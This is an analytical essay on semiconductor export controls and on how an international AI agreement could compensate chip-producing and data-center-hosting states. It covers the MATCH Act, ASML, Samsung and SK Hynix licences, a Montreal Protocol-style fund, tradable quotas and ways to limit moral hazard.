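China's share of ASML's sales also exaggerates the recent decline in Chinese orders. The AI boom was increasing ASML's sales elsewhere, which would have lowered China's share even if Chinese orders had stayed the same. The share fell from 36 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026, which Caixin's *ASML’s China Sales Slump as Export Curbs Bite* (2026) presents as a sign of the controls' growing impact.

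### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of the US Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would make allies adopt American restrictions on chipmaking machines. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a version prepared for a House committee that month, sets out the procedure:

- Within 90 days, American agencies identify the machines and parts that China and three other countries cannot match, and the factories there that make advanced chips.
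- Within 120 days, they report on their talks with allies and on "any additional incentives needed" to persuade them.
- After 240 days, the Commerce Department extends American controls to the exports of any ally that has not adopted equivalent ones. It can delay this once, by up to 60 days.
- If the ally later adopts equivalent controls, the department may lift its own. It must restore them within 60 days if American agencies find that the ally has materially weakened its rules.

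The bill as introduced gave allies 150 days, the figure Stanciuc still reported in November. Both versions would cover the servicing of machines already in China, which need regular maintenance. The committee's version mentions incentives only as a subject for the 120-day report and offers allies no money.

The MATCH Act's sponsors are concerned that American companies bear too much of the coalition's burden. Senator Pete Ricketts complained that American restrictions are stronger than those of allies and that this "puts American companies last", according to the Office of Congressman Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. The Act would equalise losses by making Dutch and Japanese companies give up the same sales as their American competitors, whereas the transfers that Chowdhry and colleagues calculated would do so by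 paying the members that lose most.

The power to block an ally's sales would also change the ally's choice. In the earlier inequality, a state that refuses to enforce avoids the whole loss L. But if American rules can block a share s of its sales anyway, refusing saves it only (1 − s) × L. Suppose matching the controls would cost a producer $2 billion a year in profit, and American rules could stop three quarters of the sales without its help. Refusing would save it $500 million, so a much smaller payment or penalty would be enough to make it join. The United States had no such power over Jordan because it could not close Jordan's land border with Iraq.

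This power depends on American parts and technology in the machines. The bill's list of important components includes DUV light sources, which ASML makes in California. If foreign toolmakers replaced American parts over time, s would fall and the ally's consent would matter more.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. This is a gross figure and probably an upper limit, because it covers roughly all the sales ASML expected to make to China in 2026. At ASML's 2025 gross margin of 52.8 percent, losing those sales would cost the company about $4.8 billion in gross profit. At ASML's 2025 tax rate of 17.7 percent, governments would lose about $840 million in tax, some of it outside the Netherlands.

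Sales to other customers would offset part of the loss. ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and planned to expand its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 (Gore-Langton 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). But the strongest growth is in EUV machines, while China buys DUV machines, so ASML could not replace every cancelled Chinese order with one from a new customer.

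The Dutch government has objected mainly to the MATCH Act's reach. Its foreign ministry called measures that apply outside a country's own borders "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc. Early in December the Dutch parliament warned Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, similarly argued in October that the bill would speed up China's development of its own machines. With a vote in Congress approaching, Prime Minister Rob Jetten sought support from France and announced a direct appeal to American lawmakers (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026)).

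ASML profits from sales to China, so Dassen's prediction serves the company's interests. It could still be right, because Chinese toolmakers would gain customers who could no longer buy from ASML. Money has played little part in the public dispute. A payment would cover ASML's lost profit, but it would not resolve the Dutch complaint that another country was making Dutch export policy.

### South Korea's factories in China

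South Korea's main concern was the factories that Samsung and SK Hynix had already built in China, which make memory chips partly with American machines. When the United States restricted exports of these machines in 2022, it gave the two companies a one-year exemption. In 2023 it replaced this with a lasting exemption by widening their status as "validated end-users". Plants with this status can receive approved American goods without applying for a licence each time.

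This was a permission much like Jordan's, with no expiry date. It cost the United States no money and protected investments that the companies could not move, but it also reduced U.S. control over what the plants received.

On 29 August 2025 the Commerce Department announced the end of the arrangement, which it called a "loophole" that favoured a handful of foreign companies over their competitors (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs*, 2025). The rule removed the Chinese subsidiaries of Samsung and SK Hynix from the list, along with a Dalian plant that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. It gave the companies 120 days' notice.

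Washington then granted Samsung and SK Hynix licences to ship chipmaking tools to China in 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. The new one-year licences limit quantities and allow certain equipment, but none for improving the technology or expanding production, as Nam explains in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026).

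| | Validated end-user status | Annual licence |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | None | One year |
| Quantity | No annual limit | Limited |
| Upgrades and expansion | Possible with approved equipment | Not allowed |

The annual licence resembles the short American waivers for Iraq's purchases of Iranian electricity, because the buyer has to reapply regularly. It gives Washington better information and more leverage, but makes long-term investments risky. Even so, the companies were spending more on equipment in China in August 2026 and upgrading existing production lines, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026). It is unclear how this fits with the ban on upgrades. They may have been using machines that needed no American licence, or buying while they still could.

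SK Hynix also tried to bargain for American machines to fill an empty part of its Dalian plant, arguing that the extra income would help pay for new plants in New York (AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026)). American officials saw the Dalian project as a possible expansion and held up approval. On 4 December Reuters reported that Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, had given up its option on the New York site. Ma (2026), in *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, uses this to argue that American controls defeat their own purpose. A spokesperson for New York's governor also blamed the US administration for failing to clear the way. The delay probably mattered, since the plan had depended on American approval. But SK Hynix had not finalised Solidigm's investment plans, and had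 suspended a review of listing the subsidiary on the stock market, citing market conditions.

SK Hynix asked for permission to earn more in China and offered investment in the United States in return. This was the closest any of these producers came to openly demanding compensation. If Washington had agreed, China's production of memory chips would have grown, so compensating the company this way would have weakened the export controls.

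### Chips for the Gulf states

The Gulf states received the most direct reward, though they buy advanced chips rather than make them. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for a large AI data center campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, prevent American technology from being diverted, and finance data centers in the United States at least as large as its own. That November, the Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements.

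Access to chips works well as an incentive because the supplier can deliver it in stages. If a data center gave a Chinese company forbidden access, the United States could refuse the next licence. By contrast, creditors could not easily reinstate the debt they cancelled for Egypt in 1991. The United States also kept the power to change the terms, and the November 2026 rule restored a licence requirement for the Emirates and other countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar incentive for an international agreement.

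The Gulf states gave up much less than a chip-producing state would. They accepted limits on their customers and suppliers, and in return they gained an industry they could not have built without American chips. Chip access is worth less to Taiwan, which makes the chips, and to South Korea, which makes their memory.

### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States started Pax Silica, a group of states that cooperate on supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists the first seven signatories of the group's declaration as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* also lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as founders, perhaps because it counts states that took part but did not sign at first. By August 2026 the declaration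 had 25 signatories.

The stated benefits are safer supplies, investment and new business. The European Union mentioned opportunities for European companies when it signed in June (European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)). These benefits could eventually be worth more than a cash payment, but they are hard to value and do not depend on how much a member has lost in China. A mining country with no chip exports can gain as much as the Netherlands. Taking part also has not given producers much protection from American pressure. South Korea was a founding signatory, and its companies still lost their lasting exemption at the end of that month.

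### Which motive mattered most

States may have joined the export controls because of payment, exemptions, American pressure or their own security interests. Most had several of these motives at once.

| | Payment or other reward | Exemption | Pressure | Own security interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom members | Large aid, given for other purposes | Old contracts | Threat to end aid | Strong |
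| Netherlands and Japan | None announced | Some American rules on foreign machines | Threat to extend those rules | Substantial, but narrower than Washington's |
| South Korea | None announced | Factories in China | Control over American machines | Alliance with the United States |
| Gulf states | Advanced chips | None announced | Power to refuse licences | Weaker |

A shared security interest seems to explain why states first adopted controls, and pressure becomes more important as the controls reach more ordinary sales. According to Truman's letter, Britain had controls on trade with the Soviet bloc before the United States did, so aid cannot have been its only reason. The Netherlands has accepted the ban on EUV exports and some limits on DUV machines, but is resisting a wider ban. American control over the machines left South Korea little choice, and the exemption mainly reduced the damage.

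Producers have made few demands for cash, but they have been giving up part of the Chinese market while the AI boom enlarged all their other markets. ASML's quarterly profit rose from €2.1 billion to €5 billion in a year in which China's share of its sales fell sharply, and South Korea's monthly chip exports more than tripled in the year to November 2026. An AI agreement that limited chip production or training would reduce the demand that has made these losses easy to bear, so producers might not accept every loss without compensation.

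## How an AI agreement could compensate states, and whether it would need to

Most proposals for an AI agreement include a reward for joining, usually access to AI systems or to the chips that run them. This would appeal to a country that wants more AI. But South Korea and the Netherlands already help produce those chips, and they would be asked to sell less under an agreement.

### What existing proposals offer

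*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things that leading AI states could share with others: inputs to AI development, such as computing power and data; access to finished AI systems; and money, such as part of AI companies' profits. A leading state could offer any of these on condition that the recipient joins a safety agreement.

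Much of their discussion concerns low- and middle-income countries, those with a national income per person of $14,005 or less in 2023. Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which host data centers, fall below that line. The main chip-producing states are above it, and so are Ireland and the United Arab Emirates.

Dennis and colleagues come closest to addressing the producers' problem when they discuss geopolitical motives. They note that American chip controls on China needed the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and suggest that leading states might share benefits to win support for similar policies. They do not propose an amount. The American benefit-sharing partnership they cite pledged $100 million to developing countries, less than a thousandth of the $125 billion a year that South Korea would lose in the earlier illustration.

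Other proposals rely on trade. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a scheme by Robert Trager and others in which an international organisation certifies that a state's AI rules meet common standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The review links the scheme to research by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. The scheme would make it expensive for states to stay out, but it would not compensate members for the sales they give up.

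The review lists two other incentives, joint research and benefit sharing, but neither would replace lost chip or data-center income. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty, under which governments would pause the development of a model if their AI safety institutes found an unacceptable risk. Producers would lose little until a pause began, so compensation could work like insurance. Members would pay in every year, and producers would receive money only if a long pause reduced their sales.

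Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would let states import the most advanced chips only if inspectors approved their AI rules. A state that lost access could regain it by complying. The plan needs the active participation of just five producers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects them to join for three reasons, none of them payment: they worry about dangerous AI, they have close ties to Washington, and they would not want an unregulated "compute haven" to undercut their own companies.

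Belfield also argues that the controls would be narrow because they would cover less than 1 percent of high-end chips. That percentage is based on the number of chips, so it is a poor guide to how much money is involved. In the Korean illustration, AI data centers accounted for more than half of the country's chip exports by value.

The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would fund its budget through assessed contributions from the members of its Executive Council, initially only the United States and China. None of the draft's fifteen articles provides for paying a state that loses chip sales, machine sales or data-center income. An appendix suggests compensating the owners of chips, but not the states that make them. Governments could buy the chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them into monitored data centers.

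This is a large gap, because the draft treaty would cost producers more than the sales it directly limits. It would also restrict research into more efficient chips and better ways of making them. Customers now replace working chips because newer ones are much better. If new chips stopped offering such large improvements, customers could keep their old ones until they wore out. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would impose costs on industry, and that countries with substantial economic resources will join only if it suits their economic and security interests.

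*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists benefit sharing among its open research questions, and Scher and Thiergart exclude it from their study of verification.

### The Montreal Protocol's fund

Governments have built a working compensation scheme for another global risk, damage to the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the chemicals that cause this damage, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators. China and India stayed out at first and wanted help with the cost of switching to substitutes. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to help pay such costs. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

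Article 10 of the Protocol requires the fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries so that they can comply. An incremental cost is the extra cost of complying, minus any savings. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $1 million of new equipment, and in the first year spends $200,000 more on chemicals but saves $100,000 on electricity. Its incremental cost for that year is $1.1 million. The calculation resembles the UN's method for measuring net losses from sanctions, but the body that applies it here has money to pay the costs it calculates.

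The fund differs from Article 50 in almost every respect that mattered to Iraq's neighbours:

- Developed countries contribute according to a scale based on UN dues, and the money must be additional to their other aid.
- Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on the committee that approves spending. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority with a majority in each group can decide.
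- Large agreements pay in instalments after independent checks, and the committee can cut the money if a country exceeds its limits.

The fund also pays to close factories. In 1999 it agreed to give China $150 million to end CFC production over about ten years. In 2013 it approved up to $385 million for China to stop producing a later group of refrigerants. China also agreed to retire unused capacity.

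The fund's budget for 2024–2026 is $965 million, the largest in its history. Every UN member belongs to the Protocol, and together they have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. Industry also helped by finding affordable substitutes, as did the Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members. Payment did not guarantee compliance. In 2018 scientists monitoring the air reported unexpected emissions of a banned CFC, a violation that the fund's own checks had missed, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the discovery.

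An AI agreement could copy the Multilateral Fund's rules more easily than its finances. The fund helps developing countries, while rich states that produced the chemicals paid their own costs. If an AI agreement divided costs the same way, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would be donors. South Korea's illustrative loss for one year is also nearly 400 times the fund's yearly budget. Chemical companies could sell substitutes to the same customers, but a memory plant that switched from AI memory to phone memory would earn about half as much from the same capacity.

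### Six ways to compensate

The designs below could be combined. They differ in who bears the cost and in how a government could collect more than it should.

| Design | Who pays | What triggers the benefit | How inspectors check | Main way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation fund | Members, on a fixed scale | Output certified below a baseline | Factory monitoring | Raising output before the baseline is set |
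| Guaranteed purchases | Members | Market price below an agreed floor | Contracts and deliveries | Reporting false prices |
| Tradable quotas | Chip buyers, through higher prices | Sale of a quota | Output compared with quotas held | Understating a chip's power |
| Buy-out | Members | Certified destruction or closure | Inspectors attend | Selling worn-out equipment, then rebuilding |
| Shared computing | States that keep data centers | Closure of a data center | Usage records | Reselling access to barred users |
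| Temporary exemption | No cash payer, but all members bear the risk | Entry into force | Yearly volume limits | Stockpiling, then seeking an extension |

Members would need to agree on a fund's compensation formula before the treaty takes effect. The formula could measure each state's loss against its average output in the three years before talks began, and cover a smaller share of that loss each year. In the Korean illustration, the government lost about $31 billion a year in tax. Replacing all of that in the first year, two thirds in the second and one third in the third would cost $62 billion. If the United States and China split this equally, each would pay about $10 billion a year for three years.

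The 2025 draft requires members to update their register of chip clusters at least every 90 days, so the fund could pay quarterly after each inspection. But China or the United States could use its veto to hold up money for a state it was in a dispute with. An escrow account could solve this by paying automatically after a clean inspection, unless both governments objected.

A formula based on output would miss losses from lower prices, which made up half of South Korea's gross loss. Guaranteed purchases could cover these losses. Suppose members promise producers at least $20,000 a chip for two million chips a year, and the market price falls to $16,000. Customers would still buy the chips, and members would pay producers the $4,000 difference on each, or $8 billion a year. The guarantee should cover only chips that the treaty already permits, for uses such as medicine or running existing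 models, because paying for extra chips to keep factories busy would add to the computing power that the agreement is meant to limit.

Tradable quotas would need no donors. Members would divide a cap on world output into quotas, which producers could sell. If chips sell for $30,000 each, a producer that makes them for $15,000 earns $15,000 on each, and one that makes them for $22,000 earns $8,000. If the second producer sells the first a million quotas for $11,000 each, it receives $11 billion instead of the $8 billion it would have earned by making the chips. The buyer gains $4 billion. The Montreal Protocol similarly lets members transfer production allowances to one another.

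Quotas could also compensate states that make no AI chips. Members could give quotas to the Netherlands and Japan, whose makers of chipmaking equipment would lose most from a cap on chip output, and let them sell the quotas to chip producers. Inspectors would have to count total computing power instead of the number of chips, or producers would put more power into each chip. The quotas would become worthless if a strict cap on training pushed demand for chips below the output limit, because no producer would need to buy them.

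A buy-out suits chips or factories that members want to remove permanently. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $31,000 for an Nvidia H100, so buying 100,000 of them would cost about $3.1 billion. Under their draft, inspectors would certify the destruction of discarded chips, and owners could not salvage parts without permission. Donors cannot easily take back a one-off payment, but this matters less if the recipient cannot quickly rebuild what it sold.

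Buying out the whole chip industry would cost far more. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions dismantling the chip supply chain so that a government that left an agreement would need longer to develop dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues think rebuilding the supply chain might take a decade or more. That delay would make the agreement much safer, but Belfield puts the cost of building the supply chain at trillions of dollars.

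If a state closes a data center to make inspections easier, other members could compensate it with computing time elsewhere. For a center with 10,000 chips, they could offer 80 million chip-hours a year, worth $160 million at $2 per chip-hour. Inspectors could stop the state from using this time for a large training run by limiting how fast data moves in and out of small groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart consider this limit promising because the chips could still run existing text models efficiently.

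The former host could keep its AI services, but it would still lose electricity sales, wages and tax revenue. It would also depend on the provider for those services. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could withdraw benefits once other countries rely on them, leaving those countries worse off than before.

Temporary exemptions would give factories time to find other work. If a plant were allowed to make a million chips above its normal limit in the first year, and that allowance fell by 250,000 each year, the exemption would end after four years and add 2.5 million chips in total. Any extension should require a new vote, so that a deadlock would end the exemption, unlike Hungary's exemption for Russian oil, which a deadlock prolongs.

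### Why producers may not need payment

The simplest argument against compensation is that the main producers are few and mostly rich. They would also benefit as much as anyone else from the safety the agreement provides. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that governments willing to sign would see the risk from AI as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s. A state with that view might accept a large loss of income, as it accepts the cost of an army.

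The earlier inequality, V + T + pF ≥ L, is one way to test this. V, the value of what a state's own enforcement achieves, depends on how much difference the state makes. The example below uses the losses from the earlier illustrations, and its other figures are invented.

| | Major producer ($ billion a year) | Small host ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the agreement to the state | 200 | 20 |
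| Chance that its exit would end the agreement | 50% | 1% |
| V | 100 | 0.2 |
| L (net loss) | 125 | 0.5 |
| Shortfall without payment or penalty | 25 | 0.3 |

The producer has a high V because the agreement might not survive without it. This is even more true of the Netherlands, since no other country makes the most advanced lithography machines. A government that knows its own decision could end the agreement has less reason to hope that others will enforce it instead. Chip producers differ in this way from most of Iraq's neighbours, which could tell themselves that goods would get through another border anyway.

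*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about two rival powers. In its model, an agreement becomes more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe, because leaving then means giving up more security. But the rivals in the model would leave to win an AI race. South Korea might leave to sell chips instead, so an agreement that is stable between Washington and Beijing could still lose chip-producing states.

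Penalties could close the rest of the gap without any payment. A 50 percent chance of losing $50 billion would offset the producer's $25 billion shortfall. The 2025 draft goes much further, requiring a state that withdraws to give 12 months' notice and then hand over or disable its monitored chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines. South Korea could lose most of its largest export industry as a result.

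The threat may be too large to believe, because the other members would also lose their chip supply. Washington might waive the penalty for a producer it depended on, as it waived its aid ban for Jordan and Turkey. A smaller penalty that members were willing to impose, such as a tariff, would probably deter a producer more.

Some producers might gain from an agreement. In one of the earlier scenarios, a 10 percent cap on output raised South Korea's income by $46 billion, about as much as the toolmaker ASML's expected sales for 2026. Compensating South Korea in that case would be a mistake. It would make more sense for chip producers to share their gain with the toolmakers that lost orders for new machines.

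These arguments seem strong enough for modest limits, such as safety tests or a small cap on output. A general compensation fund would then mainly pay companies already making record profits.

### Why some states may need it

The case for payment is much stronger when an agreement limits training or new data centers. South Korea's illustrative loss of $125 billion would be more than 5 percent of its economy, whereas the largest equalising payment in the model of the 2014 Russia sanctions was 0.65 percent of the recipient's GDP. Even a rich country would not easily accept a loss as large as South Korea's, particularly if other rich members lost much less.

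The loss could also last for decades under the 2025 draft, while a donor package might cover only the first year or two, as happened with Jordan and Turkey. A government that signs an AI agreement in a moment of alarm would face the same problem once the alarm faded, because its V would fall each year that nothing went wrong, even if the agreement was the reason.

Members would also give up some economic growth. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that signatories expect unrestricted AI to raise growth substantially and for a long time. If a country gave up one extra percentage point of growth a year, its economy would be about 10 percent smaller after a decade than it would otherwise have been. Because all members would bear this cost, it would justify transfers between them only if some lost proportionally more than others. Compensation should concentrate on losses that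 fall unusually heavily on a few states.

Those losses would fall on influential companies. Samsung and SK Hynix dominate South Korea's chip industry, and their shareholders would take a loss as soon as investors expected the agreement to last, years before a fund had paid out much. Workers and suppliers in the towns around the factories would be affected later. A payment to the national treasury might satisfy a finance minister and still leave all of these groups campaigning for withdrawal from the agreement.

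Governments could direct some of the money to the people whose skills a secret AI project would most need. Scher and colleagues point to a centre that Western and former Soviet states set up in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. A similar programme for chip engineers and AI researchers would cost far less than replacing lost exports, and it would leave fewer of them with a reason to help a secret project.

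Hosts have a different complaint, because the United States and China would write most of the rules and a country with a few data centers would have little influence over them. Its V is close to zero, since its departure would hardly affect the agreement and another country could take its customers. In the table, the small host falls short by $300 million a year, which is a large share of what it loses but very little money for the coalition. Fifty such hosts would need $15 billion a year in total, still less than the one producer's shortfall.

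The host could also leave sooner than a producer, because it would only need tenants for buildings it already had, while a producer would need buyers for billions of dollars of chips. Access to new chips is the best incentive to stay, since the data centers of a host outside the agreement would age and lose customers. In that case L is small, and the host may need no cash. The incentive fails if the host can get chips from smugglers or from a producer outside the agreement, or if the agreement denies new chips to members as well.

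Belfield expects states such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent limits on their chip imports. They are wealthy, so a cash payment would add little. Taking part in members' decisions about how many chips each country receives could be worth more to them.

Taiwan, which would probably have no vote, is the hardest case. Its chip industry gives other countries a reason to care about its security. Money from a fund that China helped control would not replace that reason. A security guarantee from the United States might, but China would probably treat it as a reason to stay out of the agreement.

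### Payment without blackmail

Any compensation scheme creates moral hazard: it gives states a reason to behave worse because someone else will bear the cost. The most obvious risk is that governments build more chip factories before an agreement so that they can claim compensation for closing them. The Multilateral Fund deals with a similar risk through cut-off dates. For example, it refused to pay for converting factories that installed equipment using ozone-depleting substances after July 1995. An AI fund could set its cut-off date before negotiations began. New factories planned by companies that expected the AI boom to continue would then get nothing, which is harsh, but paying for them would encourage more construction.

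Setting the wrong price can do as much harm as choosing the wrong date. Under a UN carbon-credit scheme, chemical companies earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms when they make a common refrigerant. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas, so companies had a reason to produce more refrigerant, and with it more of the gas. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013. Members of an AI agreement could make the same mistake by paying more for surplus chips than the chips cost to make.

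Producers essential to the agreement could also threaten to leave unless they received more. Suppose the other members value the agreement at $500 billion a year, and the producer in the table needs $25 billion to stay. It could demand any sum in between, and the others would still be better off paying than letting the agreement fail. Giving in once would encourage the remaining producers to do the same. Hungary's bargaining over the EU oil embargo showed that such a threat can work well.

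A published formula would make such threats less profitable, because a government could not win more without reopening the terms for everyone. Members could also hold back part of each payment as a deposit. If a state were due $10 billion a year and $2 billion of each year's payment stayed in escrow for five years, the deposit would grow to $10 billion, which the state would lose by leaving. The deposit would add to F, the penalty for cheating, while it was in escrow, and would count towards T, the compensation, once the state collected it.

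The deposit should protect the recipient as well as the donors. A state that closes its factories cannot easily reopen them if donors stop paying, and the United States and China would both be tempted to stop once the factories had closed. The two donors could put the first two or three years of payments into the escrow account before any closure began. If they fell behind, the recipient could keep the money already in the account and slow its remaining closures until payments resumed.
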